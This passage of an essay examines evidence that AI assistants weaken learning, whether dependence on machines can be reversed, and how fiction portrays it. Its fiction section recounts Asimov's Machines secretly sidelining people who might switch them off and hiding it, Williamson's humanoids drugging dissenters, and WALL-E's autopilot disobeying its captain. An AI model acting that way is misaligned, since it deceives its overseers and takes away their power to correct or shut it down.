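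It is also unclear whether using the assistant weakened an ability people already had or only deprived them of practice. The control group in experiment 2 had just worked through eleven problems alone, and one of the three test problems exactly repeated one of those. The assistant group could therefore do worse than the control group without doing worse than they would have before the experiment. Those who asked for answers solved a smaller share of the test problems than of the easy ones at the start, but the test was harder. The simplest reading is that they learned less, as the programmers in Shen and Tamkin's trial did.

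*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger trial, with nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey, which tested whether a different kind of assistant would help. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, about fifty classes took part in the autumn of 2023, in four 90-minute sessions that covered about 15% of the term's mathematics. Some students practised with only their textbooks and notes, some with GPT Base, which behaved like ordinary ChatGPT, and the rest with GPT Tutor, which drew on teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers (Knowledge at Wharton, *Without Guardrails Generative AI Can Harm Education*).

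Practice scores rose by 48% with GPT Base and 127% with GPT Tutor. When the students then took an exam without any help, those who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower than those who had never had an assistant. Bastani and colleagues concluded that students had used GPT Base as a "crutch". Most of the harm disappeared with GPT Tutor.

This is better evidence than the comparison between people who asked for answers and people who asked for hints, because the students did not choose their assistant. It still doesn't prove that the hints caused the difference in results, because GPT Tutor also had the correct solutions from the teachers, while GPT Base had to solve the problems itself and often got them wrong. GPT Tutor's safeguards prevented most of the harm to learning, but although it more than doubled practice scores, its users did no better in the exam than students with textbooks.

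Research on adults has found similar effects. Chalkidis and Søgaard describe a trial with almost 1,000 consultants at Boston Consulting Group who were learning data science. Those with AI did the tasks better, but were worse at answering technical questions about what they had supposedly learned. They were also worse at recognising the AI's limits, and more confident in it. Only a few of these results come from tests given long afterwards, though Liu and colleagues cite a trial by André Barcaui (2025) in which undergraduates who had used ChatGPT for coursework showed lasting deficits.

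### Brain activity and surveys

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues, 2025) was a much smaller study but drew the most public attention. In it, 54 people wrote essays with ChatGPT, a search engine or no tools while scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity. The more help people had, the weaker the connections between brain regions appeared to be. Chalkidis and Søgaard add that the ChatGPT users had trouble recalling parts of their own essays and felt little ownership of them. Kosmyna and colleagues call the result "cognitive debt", the idea that effort saved now has to be made up for later.

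The recordings don't show that anyone's brain had become worse. A person who writes less of an essay has less to do, so we would expect weaker brain activity, just as a cyclist's heart beats more slowly on an electric bike. To find a lasting effect, researchers have to take the tool away and see how people manage. Kosmyna and colleagues did this in a final session about four months after the start, but only nine of the 18 participants were ChatGPT users now writing without it, far too few to establish that AI does lasting harm. The other nine were switching in the opposite direction.

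Surveys have larger samples, but a single survey cannot show which of two linked things influences the other. For *AI Tools in Society*, Michael Gerlich (2025) surveyed more than 600 people and interviewed some of them. Those who used AI more showed less critical thinking, and cognitive offloading statistically accounted for part of the link. Younger people relied on AI more and showed less critical thinking than older people. Chalkidis and Søgaard describe the link between AI use and critical thinking as an impact of AI, but people who dislike thinking hard have more reason to use a chatbot. Age could also explain some of the link, since younger people may both use AI more and have had less time to develop their judgment.

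Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, asked more than 300 people who use AI at work about particular tasks they had done with it. The more they trusted the AI, the less critical thinking they reported. Their critical thinking had shifted towards writing good requests, checking facts and fitting the answer to its purpose. Many said they thought harder when a mistake could have serious consequences, such as legal trouble.

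This study is also correlational, and it measures how much effort people remember making, which is different from their ability. Someone may put little thought into a routine email because it needs little, and still reason well about a contract. It is mildly reassuring that people reported taking more care when the stakes were high, provided they can tell when that is. The survey cannot show whether they would still be able to think critically after ten years of rarely needing to.

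### From minutes to decades

In the randomised trials, people who got answers from an AI tended to do worse soon afterwards than people who worked without one. The argument about human decline concerns whole lives, so applying these results to it requires a large extrapolation. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the assistant, and they acknowledge that they cannot say whether the effect would last until the next day, or whether it would grow or fade with daily use.

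The effect cannot keep adding up at the same rate. If each session with an AI took another 6 points off a person's unaided score, someone who began at 77% would be unable to do any fractions after 13 sessions, and nobody thinks that happens. The harm must level off somewhere, but short experiments cannot show where. It might stop at the small gap already found, because people notice they are getting rusty or need the skill elsewhere. It might go much further in people who never need to work unaided. A short trial could even exaggerate the harm if people are most careless with a tool while it is new.

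Short trials also miss what people do with the time they save. A student who gets help with fractions may learn algebra sooner, or may be unable to learn it because algebra depends on fractions. Liu and colleagues expect the second outcome. Most of the trials measured only the skill people had offloaded, so they would miss gains or losses in other skills.

Longer studies are also difficult to interpret. Dahmani and Bohbot's follow-up of GPS users was very small, and its participants were not assigned to use GPS. Trends across whole populations are even harder to interpret. In *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (2018), Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg studied the intelligence tests that Norwegian men take before military service. Scores rose from one generation to the next until the men born in the mid-1970s, then began to fall. The same rise and fall appeared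 among brothers, so the cause was environmental rather than a change in which families had children. But the fall began with men who had finished school before smartphones existed, and nobody has established what caused it. If scores fall again among people who grew up with chatbots, people may blame the chatbots, but that will be just as hard to prove.

A better study would randomly assign people to different ways of using AI for a year or more, then test them without it at the end and again some months later. The second test would separate people who were out of practice from those who had lost something they could not easily regain. But even that study would involve adults who had learned to read, calculate and argue before they used a chatbot. To learn what happens to people who never did those things alone, researchers would have to follow children for decades and compare them with others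 who had grown up without AI, who may soon be hard to find.

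## When dependence becomes hard to reverse

The long-term argument depends mainly on the third of the five premises, which is that people will not always be able to reverse the harm caused by dependence on machines. In some cases, the harm would be serious but temporary. For example, if children who grew up with chatbots turned out to reason badly, a country could change its schools and the next generation might do better.

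Suppose a decline deprives a society of one unit of wellbeing a year. If the society reverses it after 30 years, it has lost 30 units, plus the effort of retraining. If it can never reverse the decline and lasts another 3,000 years, it loses 3,000 units, although the harm in any one year is the same. Reversibility also matters when a society is unsure whether dependence is a loss. It can try dependence for a generation and change its mind, but after lock-in it can't go back even if it decides that dependence was a mistake.

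It is hard to establish that a loss is permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns that a society's failure to recover by some date does not show that it never could. Anyone who calls a loss irreversible has to explain why no realistic way to recover remains.

### Three sources of lock-in

People may be unable to give up a machine because nobody is left who can do the work without it, or because the system has become too complex for people to run. Or they may be able to give it up but refuse because they would lose too much.

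A lost skill is the easiest of these to repair if a teacher or a good record remains. Dependence that comes from complexity is harder to reverse, because there may never have been a human skill to recover. A modern processor has billions of transistors, and engineers lay them out with software that runs on earlier processors. Nobody could ever do this by hand, so without the software people would have to go back to much simpler chips.

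Synthetic fertiliser shows that people can be locked into a technology simply because giving it up would do too much damage. Chemists understand the process well and people can run the factories, but roughly half the world's population eats food grown with the fertiliser, and a government that banned it overnight would cause a famine. Few people resent this dependence, so lock-in is not harmful in itself, but it matters if the thing people cannot give up turns out to be bad for them.

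Butler mainly points to what people would lose by giving up machines. He answers readers who think it impossible to destroy every machine "under the present condition of human affairs" that "the mischief is already done". In *Erewhon*, the treatise against machines estimates that people stripped of every tool and all mechanical knowledge would be extinct within six weeks, and the civil war over whether to destroy the machines is said to have halved the country's population.

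In the passage by Kaczynski that Joy quotes, the decisions that keep the system running become too complex for people to make. Nobody could then take over from the machines, and switching them off "would amount to suicide". Forster's "The Machine Stops" adds the danger that people lose their skills.

Both arguments are more convincing about an abrupt exit than a slow one. Britain could not have scrapped its steam engines in a week in 1863, but that does not show what it could have done in fifty years. Similarly, a country that would starve without fertiliser next spring might reduce its use over decades. A slow exit is difficult for a different reason: several governments in a row have to keep paying for it while the machine still works.

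Japan quickly stopped using nuclear power after the Fukushima accident of 2011. Reactors had supplied about 30% of its electricity before the accident, and from September 2013 it ran none of them for almost two years. It made up the difference by burning more imported gas, oil and coal, at great expense, and by using less power. It could do this because it still had its older power stations. Had it demolished them, switching off the reactors would have been far more dangerous.

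### When the last specialist retires

An invented example shows how a profession can lose a skill without anyone deciding to drop it. Take 1,000 specialists with 30-year careers and evenly spread ages, so that about 33 retire each year. From now on, a machine does the work and their replacements never learn to do it unaided. After *t* years, the number who still can is

1,000 × (1 − *t*/30).

After 15 years 500 can do it, and after 30 years none can, so no one is left to teach it.

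The chance to reverse this ends before the last specialist leaves. If a newcomer must train beside an expert for five years, training has to start by year 25. By then 167 experts remain, all within five years of retirement. Their employers may see no reason to hurry, because the machine does the work and output has not fallen. The example is also optimistic because it assumes people keep a skill for decades without using it.

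Now suppose the profession reserves 60 places, or 6% of the total, for people who work without the machine and train their own successors. Filling them takes only two new trainees a year.

| Years from now | Can do it, no group kept | Can do it, group of 60 kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 15 | 500 | 530 |
| 25 | 167 | 217 |
| 30 | 0 | 60 |

For most of the period the group makes little difference to the total, but after year 30 the skill can spread again only if the group exists. If each expert can teach two people at a time and training takes three years, the number of experts triples every three years. Ignoring the few who retire meanwhile, 60 experts become 180, then 540, then 1,620, so the profession is back above 1,000 in nine years. A group of six would take 15 years, only six years longer, but with no experts left, nobody could start the recovery.

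A group of six would be fragile, though. It would need one new trainee every five years, and a couple of resignations could end it. Sixty people also could not do the work of 1,000 if the machine failed tomorrow.

People might be able to relearn a lost skill from the machine itself. A chatbot can explain a procedure to any number of learners, and some workers do seem to have learned from their AI assistants. But this fails if the machine has broken down, or if people want the skill to check whether they can trust the machine. The machine may also never have had the part of a manual skill that experts learned by touch.

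### Knowledge that people had to rediscover

Until 1989, a plant in Tennessee made a material code-named Fogbank for some American nuclear warheads. When the government later decided to refurbish those warheads, officials found that they no longer knew how to make it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, reported in 2009 that the nuclear weapons programme had kept few records and that almost all the experienced staff had retired or left. Relearning the process cost tens of millions of dollars and delayed the refurbishment by at least a year.

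Better records might not have been enough. According to an account from Los Alamos National Laboratory, engineers followed the old process and still got the wrong result. They eventually traced the problem to modern cleaning methods, which removed an impurity from one of the ingredients. The earlier workers had relied on the impurity without knowing it, so they could not have written it down.

In an older case, a machine helped to hide the Royal Navy's loss of its ability to prevent scurvy. The navy began issuing lemon juice to its sailors in 1795, and the disease almost vanished from the fleet. In the 1860s it switched to West Indian limes, which contain much less vitamin C. Few people noticed the difference, because steamships had shortened most voyages and sailors reached fresh food before they fell ill. When a British Arctic expedition of 1875 developed scurvy despite its lime juice,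 many doctors concluded that juice had never been the cure, and some later blamed tainted meat. Researchers began to recover the lost knowledge in 1907, when Axel Holst and Theodor Frølich produced scurvy in guinea pigs by restricting their diet. Steamships had kept the navy from finding out that it could no longer prevent scurvy, even though they had not taken over that task.

Automation did not cause either loss, and people reversed both, though with difficulty. These recoveries give less reason for optimism than they seem to, because a search for rediscovered knowledge will find only cases that ended well. No one has recovered the formula for Greek fire, the Byzantine navy's incendiary weapon, though no one has needed it for centuries.

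The people who recovered these skills also had other abilities to draw on. The weapons engineers had lost a recipe but still knew chemistry. If machines weakened reasoning and judgment generally, as people worried about broad deskilling fear, there would be fewer abilities left for relearning lost skills. The historical cases are therefore weak evidence about enfeeblement.

### How the US Navy went back to the stars

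The best-documented recovery of a skill lost to a machine is the US Navy's return to celestial navigation, which means working out a ship's position from the sun, moon, planets and stars. According to the Los Angeles Times' *In the era of GPS, Naval Academy revives celestial navigation* (2015), the Naval Academy cut its required course in 1998, after teaching the subject for more than a century. GPS could locate a ship to within feet, while a skilled navigator with a sextant might get within a mile and a half. According to Arneson's Navy press release, *Charting a New Course* (2015), the Academy removed the subject in 2006. Both dates may be right if some teaching continued after the required course ended.

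With no backup for GPS, the Navy resumed training ships' navigators in 2011, four years before the Academy's lessons returned.

The Navy could revive celestial navigation largely because others had kept the skill alive. The US Merchant Marine Academy, which trains officers for cargo ships, had never stopped teaching it, and one of its instructors shared his materials. The Naval Academy still had its sextants, although collectors had asked for them in 1998. Textbooks described the skill, and the head of the Navy could order the lessons back. The Navy also had time, since GPS kept working while officers relearned the older method.

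The Navigation Foundation, which trained no successors, did less to preserve celestial navigation than one school with a steady intake of students. Terry Carraway, a retired Navy captain, founded it in the early 1980s to preserve the skill, and at its peak it had more than 500 navigators. It disbanded in 2002. "The old celestial navigators all passed away," Carraway told the Los Angeles Times.

In 2016 the crew of the destroyer USS *Benfold* navigated from Japan to Guam without GPS. Their commander, Justin Harts, admits in *CELNAV US Merchant Marine Cadets Help Navy Knock Rust Off Sextants* that he was too rusty at celestial navigation to teach it, so he asked four visiting cadets from the Merchant Marine Academy to help. They covered 1,341 miles with sextants, a watch, a pocket calculator and printed tables, and never strayed more than four miles from their course. That was accurate enough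 to find Guam, which is about 33 miles long. By the end, cadets and crew were competing daily for accuracy.

One voyage with expert help does not show that the whole fleet could navigate this way. The Academy's new lessons totaled three hours, though nearly 600 midshipmen a year also got some practice on summer cruises. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Instill Fundamentals Seamanship and Navigation* says that sextants on most Coast Guard ships get more attention during annual property inventories than from the officers who should be using them. The Navy can teach the skill again but probably can't rely on it yet.

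### Regulators and manual flying

Aviation regulators have tried to prevent a similar loss. The American regulator, the FAA, asked for more flying by hand in an alert, *Manual Flight Operations* (2013). AVweb's *FAA Urges Maintenance Of Manual Flight Skills* quotes the FAA's reason, "an increase in manual handling errors", and reports its concern that constant use of automation could make pilots slower to recover an aircraft in trouble. The business aviation association NBAA (2013) passed on the advice to practise when the workload was low. European regulators followed in April, but EASA's *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2013) states that its recommendations are not mandatory.

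In 2017 the FAA asked airlines to write manual flying into their policies, teach it on the ground and reinforce it in flight training and proficiency checks. *New Guidance for Flight Path Management* (Werfelman, 2022) reports that five years later the agency cited persistent "vulnerabilities" in how crews manage automation and drafted guidance that included more opportunities to fly by hand. The final version, *Flightpath Management* (FAA, 2022), again offers recommended practices.

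Regulators repeated their advice for nearly ten years, which suggests that advice alone was not enough, though they may simply have been refining their guidance. An airline gains little from hand flying on an ordinary day. The evidence behind the advice is also weaker than it sounds. FAA training material states that skills such as navigation and recognising failures "erode quickly if not practiced", but the study it cites, by Casner and colleagues, did not follow pilots over time and so could not measure how quickly their skills eroded.

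Pilots can recover their skills fairly easily because they all learned to fly by hand and airliners still have manual controls. If a manufacturer removed those controls, training pilots to fly its planes by hand would be useless. Similarly, the Naval Academy's lessons in celestial navigation would have been harder to restore without sextants.

The sailors and pilots regained or kept a skill while still using the machine. Their experience shows that people can undo one source of lock-in, the loss of skill, when doing so takes few resources, but not that they could leave a system too complex for anyone to run.

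### Whether delegation is reversible in practice

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* proposes testing for this kind of dependence by checking whether delegation "remains reversible in practice", not whether people keep a nominal right to withdraw it. To pass, people must be able to see what the system is doing, identify the parts responsible and stop them, and someone must have the authority to order them stopped. Essential work must also continue in the meantime.

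A city might let an AI system run its water supply under a contract that gives the city a formal right to withdraw with 30 days' notice. To find out whether it could use that right, the city would have to ask who would run the pumps, whether they have the tools, and when they last tried. If nobody has tried to run them without the AI, the city does not know whether its dependence is reversible.

The test is useful because people can apply it now, without predicting how capable machines will become. They would have to repeat it, since the city could pass today and fail in ten years under the same contract. Every city could also pass separately while the country fails. If a hundred cities plan to call on the same thirty retired engineers, those engineers could help any one city but not all of them in the same week.

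Even a successful shutdown of one system may not stop other systems that have already acted on its output, and it does not undo what they did.

### What the safeguards cost

The analysis recommends fallback systems, retained expertise and rehearsed transitions, all of which cost money or output while the machine is working.

A fallback system has to be independent of whatever it replaces. A second AI service in the same data centre is no help when the data centre loses power. The owner therefore has to pay for and maintain separate equipment that is mostly idle. When people can't understand the main system, the fallback also has to offer a simpler service. Engineers who could not balance a complex electricity grid by hand might still supply each district for a few hours a day, which would keep people alive but close many businesses.

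How much performance an organisation gives up to retain a skill depends on how many people keep it. In the earlier example, a bank's 1,000 accountants score 95 with the machine and 60 without it after ten years. If 60 of them always work unaided and score 80, the bank's average falls from 95 to 94.1. If all 1,000 work unaided one day in five instead, it falls to 92. The small group lowers the average much less, but during an outage the bank averages only 61.2, compared with 80 if everyone has practised. A small group mainly protects against losing the skill for good, so an organisation that also wants protection against a sudden failure needs general practice as well.

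Experts kept as a backup also need real work. If they spend their careers waiting for a machine to fail, they will lose their skill, and able recruits may not want the job. The Merchant Marine Academy avoided this by teaching celestial navigation as an ordinary part of training ship's officers.

Rehearsals interrupt normal work and can be dangerous. The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 happened during a test of whether a slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps until the backup generators started. Most drills are far less dangerous, but a hospital that switches off its records system for a day to test how staff cope will treat some patients more slowly and make some mistakes. It has to weigh that harm against the larger harm of an unrehearsed failure, which may never happen.

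Competition makes safeguards harder to sustain, because a firm that pays for them has higher costs than a rival that does not. Regulators can remove that disadvantage by making safeguards compulsory, but consumers would then pay more for a benefit they seldom see.

Governments can also lose interest in maintaining safeguards. Lawfare's *Manual Procedures As Protection Against Cyber Threats* reports that a 1997 military exercise exposed serious weaknesses in the Defense Department's computer systems. The Naval Academy still cut its course in celestial navigation the following year and did not resume the lessons for 17 years. Butler ends his letter by complaining that people are "absolutely acquiescent in our bondage". Safeguards can keep dependence reversible, but they cannot make people want to reverse it, or even continue paying for the safeguards.

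## How fiction portrays dependence on machines

Novelists and film-makers have often imagined societies that can no longer give up their machines, or no longer want to. Fiction can follow such a society for centuries, which no experiment can do, and show how dependence might feel. In some stories, the machine breaks down or people have lost a skill they turn out to need. In others, the machines work perfectly and the people waste away. In a few, people keep their abilities, but the machines stop them from using those abilities, for their own good.

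### Forster's Machine

*The Machine Stops* (Forster, 1909) describes a future in which almost everyone lives alone underground in a small hexagonal room. Vashti, the main character, has buttons for food, music, clothing and hot baths, and a chair that carries her around. She knows several thousand people, talks to them through a glowing plate, and gives ten-minute lectures on the history of music. She has no teeth or hair. Forster wrote the story in reply to one of H. G. Wells's utopias. It is fantasy, which Forster described in *The eternal moment, and other stories* (1928) as flying "with even less justification towards the countries of the future".

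The people in the story have grown physically weak. A man boarding an air-ship drops his copy of the Book of the Machine, the manual everyone lives by. The floor of his room would have lifted it back to him, but here he feels the muscles of his arm to see how they have failed him and leaves the book where it is. Vashti treads on the pages. People have also lost their sense of distance. Vashti's son Kuno recovers his by pacing the railway platform outside his room until he is tired. He exercises until he can hold out a pillow for several minutes, then climbs an old ventilation shaft and reaches the surface without a permit. The Mending Apparatus, which repairs the rest of the Machine, sends out long white worms that drag him back.

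Kuno's training shows that one determined person can regain a lost ability, but his only remedy for everyone else is to keep telling them that he has seen the hills of Wessex. Engelsberg Ideas' *Great Books* says modern readers find this remedy less suggestive than the Machine itself.

Forster's story is strongest in its portrayal of lock-in. After Kuno's escape, the Central Committee abolishes the respirators that people need to breathe outside. Hardly anyone objects, because hardly anyone goes out, and lecturers on the sea find that they can compile new lectures from old ones. People thus lose their last means of leaving without missing it. They also begin to worship the Machine openly. In the last part of the story (Project Gutenberg edition), the people who understood the whole Machine are long dead. They left full directions, but each of their successors has mastered only a portion,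 and people serve the Machine "with increased efficiency and decreased intelligence".

The breakdown begins with sighing noises in the music. Vashti complains to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus, which promises to put things right. She threatens to complain to the Central Committee, but learns that she can do so only through the committee she is complaining about. After a while she hears the sighs as part of the melody. People get used to mouldy fruit and stinking bath water in the same way. Then beds fail to appear all over the world, and nobody can get used to going without sleep. The committee calms the public by admitting that the Mending Apparatus itself needs repair. A famous lecturer urges everyone to wait patiently for its recovery, and his audience applauds.

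In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops", the Mending Apparatus repairs every other part of the Machine, but it has no backup itself because nobody can repair it by hand. A company that relied on one AI system to find faults in its other AI systems would be in a similar position, unless it kept some people who could check that system. Forster's authorities try to train people too late, and they ask the inhabitants of Sumatra to familiarise themselves with a central power station that is far away in France.

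Eventually the whole communication system stops, and with it the hum that everyone has heard since birth. The silence kills thousands outright. Vashti opens her door, which still works because its simple hinge does not need the power station. She sees a tunnel full of screaming people and shuts the door. She and Kuno die together in the ruins, but first he tells her that people are still living on the surface.

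Forster shows abilities weakening and the chance to turn back disappearing, the second and third of the five premises, but he hardly shows why each step towards the Machine once seemed a good idea. His Machine also decays, whereas in the fourth premise machines improve. If it had kept improving, it might have become able to repair itself, and Vashti would have gone on lecturing until she died of old age.

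The decline is partly forced. The authorities kill babies who look likely to grow strong, refuse Kuno permission to become a father, and punish offenders by leaving them to die on the surface. Forster has a biological reason to include the killings, since children do not inherit the effects of their parents' idleness. Without the killings, Vashti's neighbours would have had babies with ordinary muscles. Those children might have become weak through lack of use, but they could have trained as Kuno did.

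### Arithmetic as a secret weapon

*The Feeling of Power* (Asimov, 1958) describes a future in which nobody remembers that people could once do arithmetic without a computer. Earth has been at war with Deneb for years, computers design the next computers, and everyone important carries a pocket computer. Myron Aub, a low-grade technician, reconstructs ancient computers as a hobby and works out from them how to multiply on paper.

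Aub's superior, Shuman, shows him off to a general and a congressman, who ask for 17 times 23. Aub multiplies 17 by 3 to get 51 and by 2 to get 34, writes the 34 one place to the left, and adds to get 391. The congressman checks the answer on his computer and asks how Aub guessed it. Aub explains that he remembers seven times three as 21 because the computer always gives 21, and the congressman objects that this doesn't mean it always will. The congressman has lost the technique and no longer knows that arithmetic has reasons behind it, so a correct method looks to him like a trick that has happened to work so far.

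Asimov does not explain how people lost the ability to do arithmetic. The loss has done no visible harm, because the computers never fail. It is also reversible, since Aub learns arithmetic from the machines that replaced it and the congressman picks it up in a week. They relearn it quickly because they have lost only one narrow skill and kept their general intelligence. The story therefore illustrates the second premise and contradicts the third.

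The harm in the story comes from relearning arithmetic. The government starts a secret Project Number, which the congressman promotes as "liberation from the machine". The general wants warships without computers, which would take a fifth of the time to build at a tenth of the cost, and then missiles steered by a man inside. "A man is much more dispensable than a computer," he explains. Aub, who had hoped his discovery would benefit people, kills himself. At the funeral, Shuman works out nine times seven in his head and enjoys the feeling of power.

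The story reverses real-world economics, in which computers do sums for almost nothing, so it makes more sense as satire on the military than as a forecast. But it raises a difficulty for the view that recovering a skill is good in itself, because Aub's society becomes more capable without its machines and uses the gain to kill people more cheaply.

### People who dwindle while the machines work

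In H. G. Wells's *The Time Machine* (1895), the Time Traveller visits the year 802,701 and meets the Eloi, who are small, gentle and childlike. They live on fruit in decaying palaces and lose interest in everything within minutes. When one of them nearly drowns in front of her companions, none of them tries to help. In the chapter "The Sunset of Mankind", the Traveller theorizes that humans owed their strength and intelligence to hardship, and that both faded once people had conquered disease, danger and want. In this theory, evolution removes abilities over hundreds of thousands of years, so the decline doesn't require individuals to lose skills through lack of practice.

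The Traveller then admits that his explanation was simple and plausible but wrong. Below ground he finds the Morlocks, the descendants of industrial workers, who still tend machinery, supply the Eloi with clothes, and eat them. Ease has weakened the Eloi, but they depend on other people at least as much as on machines. Readers who cite the Eloi as an example of decline through automation are repeating the theory that the Traveller had to revise. The Morlocks are also evidence against a simple link between machines and decline, because they work with machines every day and have kept more initiative than the Eloi.

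In John W. Campbell's story "Twilight" (1934), a time traveller from the year 3059 visits a future seven million years away. Delgado writes in *Twilight*, an entry in a database of time-travel fiction, that mankind has atrophied in this future because of its reliance on machines. People have huge heads and wonderful brains, but no one knows how to restart the thinking machines that somebody switched off long ago. According to Black Gate's *The Real “Twilight”*, curiosity and wonder have died, while machines that should have stopped long ago carry on with their tasks across the solar system.

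Campbell's people are still intelligent but have lost their motivation. They could presumably find the switch if they cared to look. A test of fractions or memory would not detect their decline, and compulsory practice would not cure it. Their condition resembles the one Rousse fears, in which people lose the capacity to care about anything. In *Twilight (Campbell short story)*, Kenlin sets one of the thinking machines to build a machine that has the curiosity humans have lost, rather than trying to revive the humans.

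Campbell blames an easy life for the loss of curiosity, which is the least convincing part of his story. Charles Darwin had enough family money that he never needed a job, and this gave him time to follow his curiosity, including eight years studying barnacles. An easy life may affect other people differently, but Campbell asserts without argument that it would affect everyone the same way.

In Pixar's film *WALL-E* (2008), a company called Buy n Large has buried the Earth in rubbish and sent the population into space on cruise ships. One of these ships, the *Axiom*, left on a five-year cruise and has been travelling for 700 years. Its passengers ride in floating chairs, drink their meals from cups and talk to screens even when a friend is beside them. They are weak partly from idleness and partly because long exposure to low gravity has thinned their bones. The captain has little to do except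 read the morning announcements.

The passengers in *WALL-E* recover with surprising ease. A robot brings a living plant aboard, and the captain begins asking the ship's computer about soil, the sea and dancing. He then stands up and switches off the autopilot, which has been following an old secret order never to return to Earth. The passengers go home and learn to farm. The film therefore shows dependence that people can reverse, at least once one of them becomes curious. The autopilot disobeys the captain partly for dramatic reasons, because the story would lack an ending if the passengers simply stayed content in their chairs.

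### Machines that know best

In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), Underhill sells household robots until much better ones, called humanoids, arrive in town. The humanoids exist "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". They offer a free trial, and customers sign over their property in return for permanent service. The humanoids then take over any activity that could hurt someone, including driving and cooking, and install doors that only they can open. Underhill's daughter gives up the violin because the humanoids play better than she ever will, a small example of what Anders called Promethean shame.

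The humanoids give drugs or brain surgery to people who remain unhappy. Their inventor tries to destroy the central machine that directs them, but fails. They operate on him, and he wakes cheerful and without his old regrets. At the end, Underhill assures the humanoids that he is perfectly happy, because he knows they will drug him or operate on his brain if he isn't.

Williamson covers the first step better than most writers, since nobody has to accept the free trial. But he doesn't show people's abilities weakening. Underhill can still drive, but the humanoids will not let him. Reserving some tasks for unaided practice would help Vashti's neighbours but not Underhill, because the humanoids forbid practice as well. The change also takes only weeks, so it resembles a takeover by kind invaders more than a gradual decline.

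In Asimov's milder story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), set in 2052, four computers known as the Machines manage the economies of the world's four regions. Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, notices small inefficiencies that the Machines should not have allowed. These inefficiencies have damaged the careers and businesses of people connected with the Society for Humanity, which opposes the Machines. Byerley suspects the Society of sabotaging the system by disobeying the Machines' instructions, and wants to suppress it.

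The robot psychologist Susan Calvin explains that the mistakes are deliberate. The Machines must not harm humans, and they have extended this rule to humanity as a whole. They believe humanity would suffer without them, so they are gently taking influence away from anyone who might switch them off. They keep this secret to avoid anger and resistance.

The people in this story lose power without becoming weak or stupid, so the story leaves out the second premise. It also supplies a step missing from Kaczynski's argument, because Byerley loses the power to set the system's aims once he cannot tell a mistake from a policy. He could not find out by testing whether delegation was still reversible, because the Machines could arrange for the test to go badly.

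Calvin is untroubled, arguing that humanity never controlled its own future, which always depended on economic and natural forces that people did not understand, and that the Machines at least manage those forces well. But people could respond to droughts by learning to irrigate, whereas the Machines notice opposition and act to defeat it, which leaves people with less control over the Machines than they had over the weather.

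### The same machines under different owners

Marshall Brain, who founded the website HowStuffWorks, published his short novel *Manna* online in 2003. It opens in an American fast-food restaurant that installs a program called Manna to manage its staff. Manna gives the workers instructions through headsets, one small action at a time. The restaurant becomes cleaner and more profitable, so its competitors buy similar software. The programs then begin sharing records, so a worker dismissed by one company may find that no other will hire him. Robots eventually replace the workers. The narrator ends up in a bleak government dormitory with free food and no realistic way out.

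Of these stories, *Manna* gives the clearest account of the first and fourth premises. Every company has a good reason to buy the software, and the software keeps improving. The story also resembles Braverman's account of deskilling, except that a program replaces the planning office.

In the second half, visitors bring the narrator to a community in Australia where his father had bought him a share. It uses the same kinds of robots, but every member owns an equal part of them and receives an equal income. People study, invent things and play. Many have a spinal implant that can exercise their body while they think about something else. The system can also use the implant to cut off people's control of their bodies if they are about to attack someone.

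Brain presents the Australian community as close to ideal, yet its members depend on machines more deeply than the restaurant workers did. The two societies differ in who owns the machines and who benefits from them, which supports the view that such terms can make dependence good or bad. But this favorable picture relies on the terms never changing. Brain does not ask what the members could do if the people or programs in charge of the implants began to use them for something else.

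### *Dune* and the refusal

Frank Herbert's *Dune* (1965) is set thousands of years after a holy war, the Butlerian Jihad, destroyed thinking machines and left behind a commandment: "Thou shalt not make a machine in the likeness of a human mind." The name probably refers to Samuel Butler, whose Erewhonians also destroyed their machines. One character explains that people had handed their thinking over to machines in the hope of becoming free, but this only let other people with machines enslave them. In her account, the danger came from the machines' owners, as it does in *Manna*.

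Without computers, people in *Dune* have trained their own abilities to an extraordinary level. Specialists called mentats do the calculations and analysis for noble families. Herbert in effect reverses the second premise, since abilities grow because people need them. But hardly anyone is freer. The empire is feudal, and its starships depend on navigators who take a drug, spice, which comes from a single planet. Whoever controls that planet can stop interstellar travel. The ban on computers has thus replaced dependence on machines with a dependence that is just as hard to escape. Herbert also presents the earlier period, when people gradually handed their thinking over to machines, almost entirely as legend.

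### What makes the path believable

Writers who portray this decline have to persuade readers that sensible people would let themselves become helpless. They do this largely by showing how comfortable dependence is. In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops", Vashti's screen does not show the finer expressions on a person's face, but it is good enough for practical purposes. Most readers have phoned a relative they could have visited, so they can imagine settling for such a screen.

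Gradual decline is hard to portray in a story, because a few small steps are dull and hundreds would be unreadable. Forster shows a few, such as the loss of the respirators and the noises that people stop noticing. Other writers skip the steps. Wells jumps ahead 800,000 years, Campbell seven million, and *WALL-E* 700. The audience sees a comfortable present and helpless descendants, and assumes a steady decline between the two. The experiments on memory and reasoning have not established such a decline.

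Resistance seems futile in stories that have no villain. Forster's Central Committee announces each change but yields to pressures that nobody can trace, so Kuno could not have saved anyone by overthrowing it. Later writers have tended to add a villain. The 2004 film *I, Robot* borrows the premise of "The Evitable Conflict" but turns the Machines' quiet guidance into a robot uprising. In the *Dune* prequels that Herbert's son began publishing with Kevin J. Anderson, the thinking machines have conquered much of humanity, and the Jihad becomes a war of liberation. These changes make the plots more exciting but remove the idea that people became dependent on machines without being forced.

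People who have declined gradually may not know it, so the stories also compare them with people who still had the earlier abilities. The Time Traveller and Kenlin come from the past, the captain of the *Axiom* watches old recordings, and Forster's narrator addresses readers who can still pick up a book. Researchers need a similar comparison, such as the Polish endoscopists' results from before they used AI.

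The witness usually judges as well as remembers. Forster's narrator introduces Vashti as a "swaddled lump of flesh" with a face as white as a fungus, so readers feel disgust before they learn that she is busy, sociable and mostly content. By her own standards, her life goes well until the beds fail. The description makes the fifth premise, that comfortable dependence is a loss, feel obvious without giving a reason for it.

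### Ease and obsolescence in 300 works

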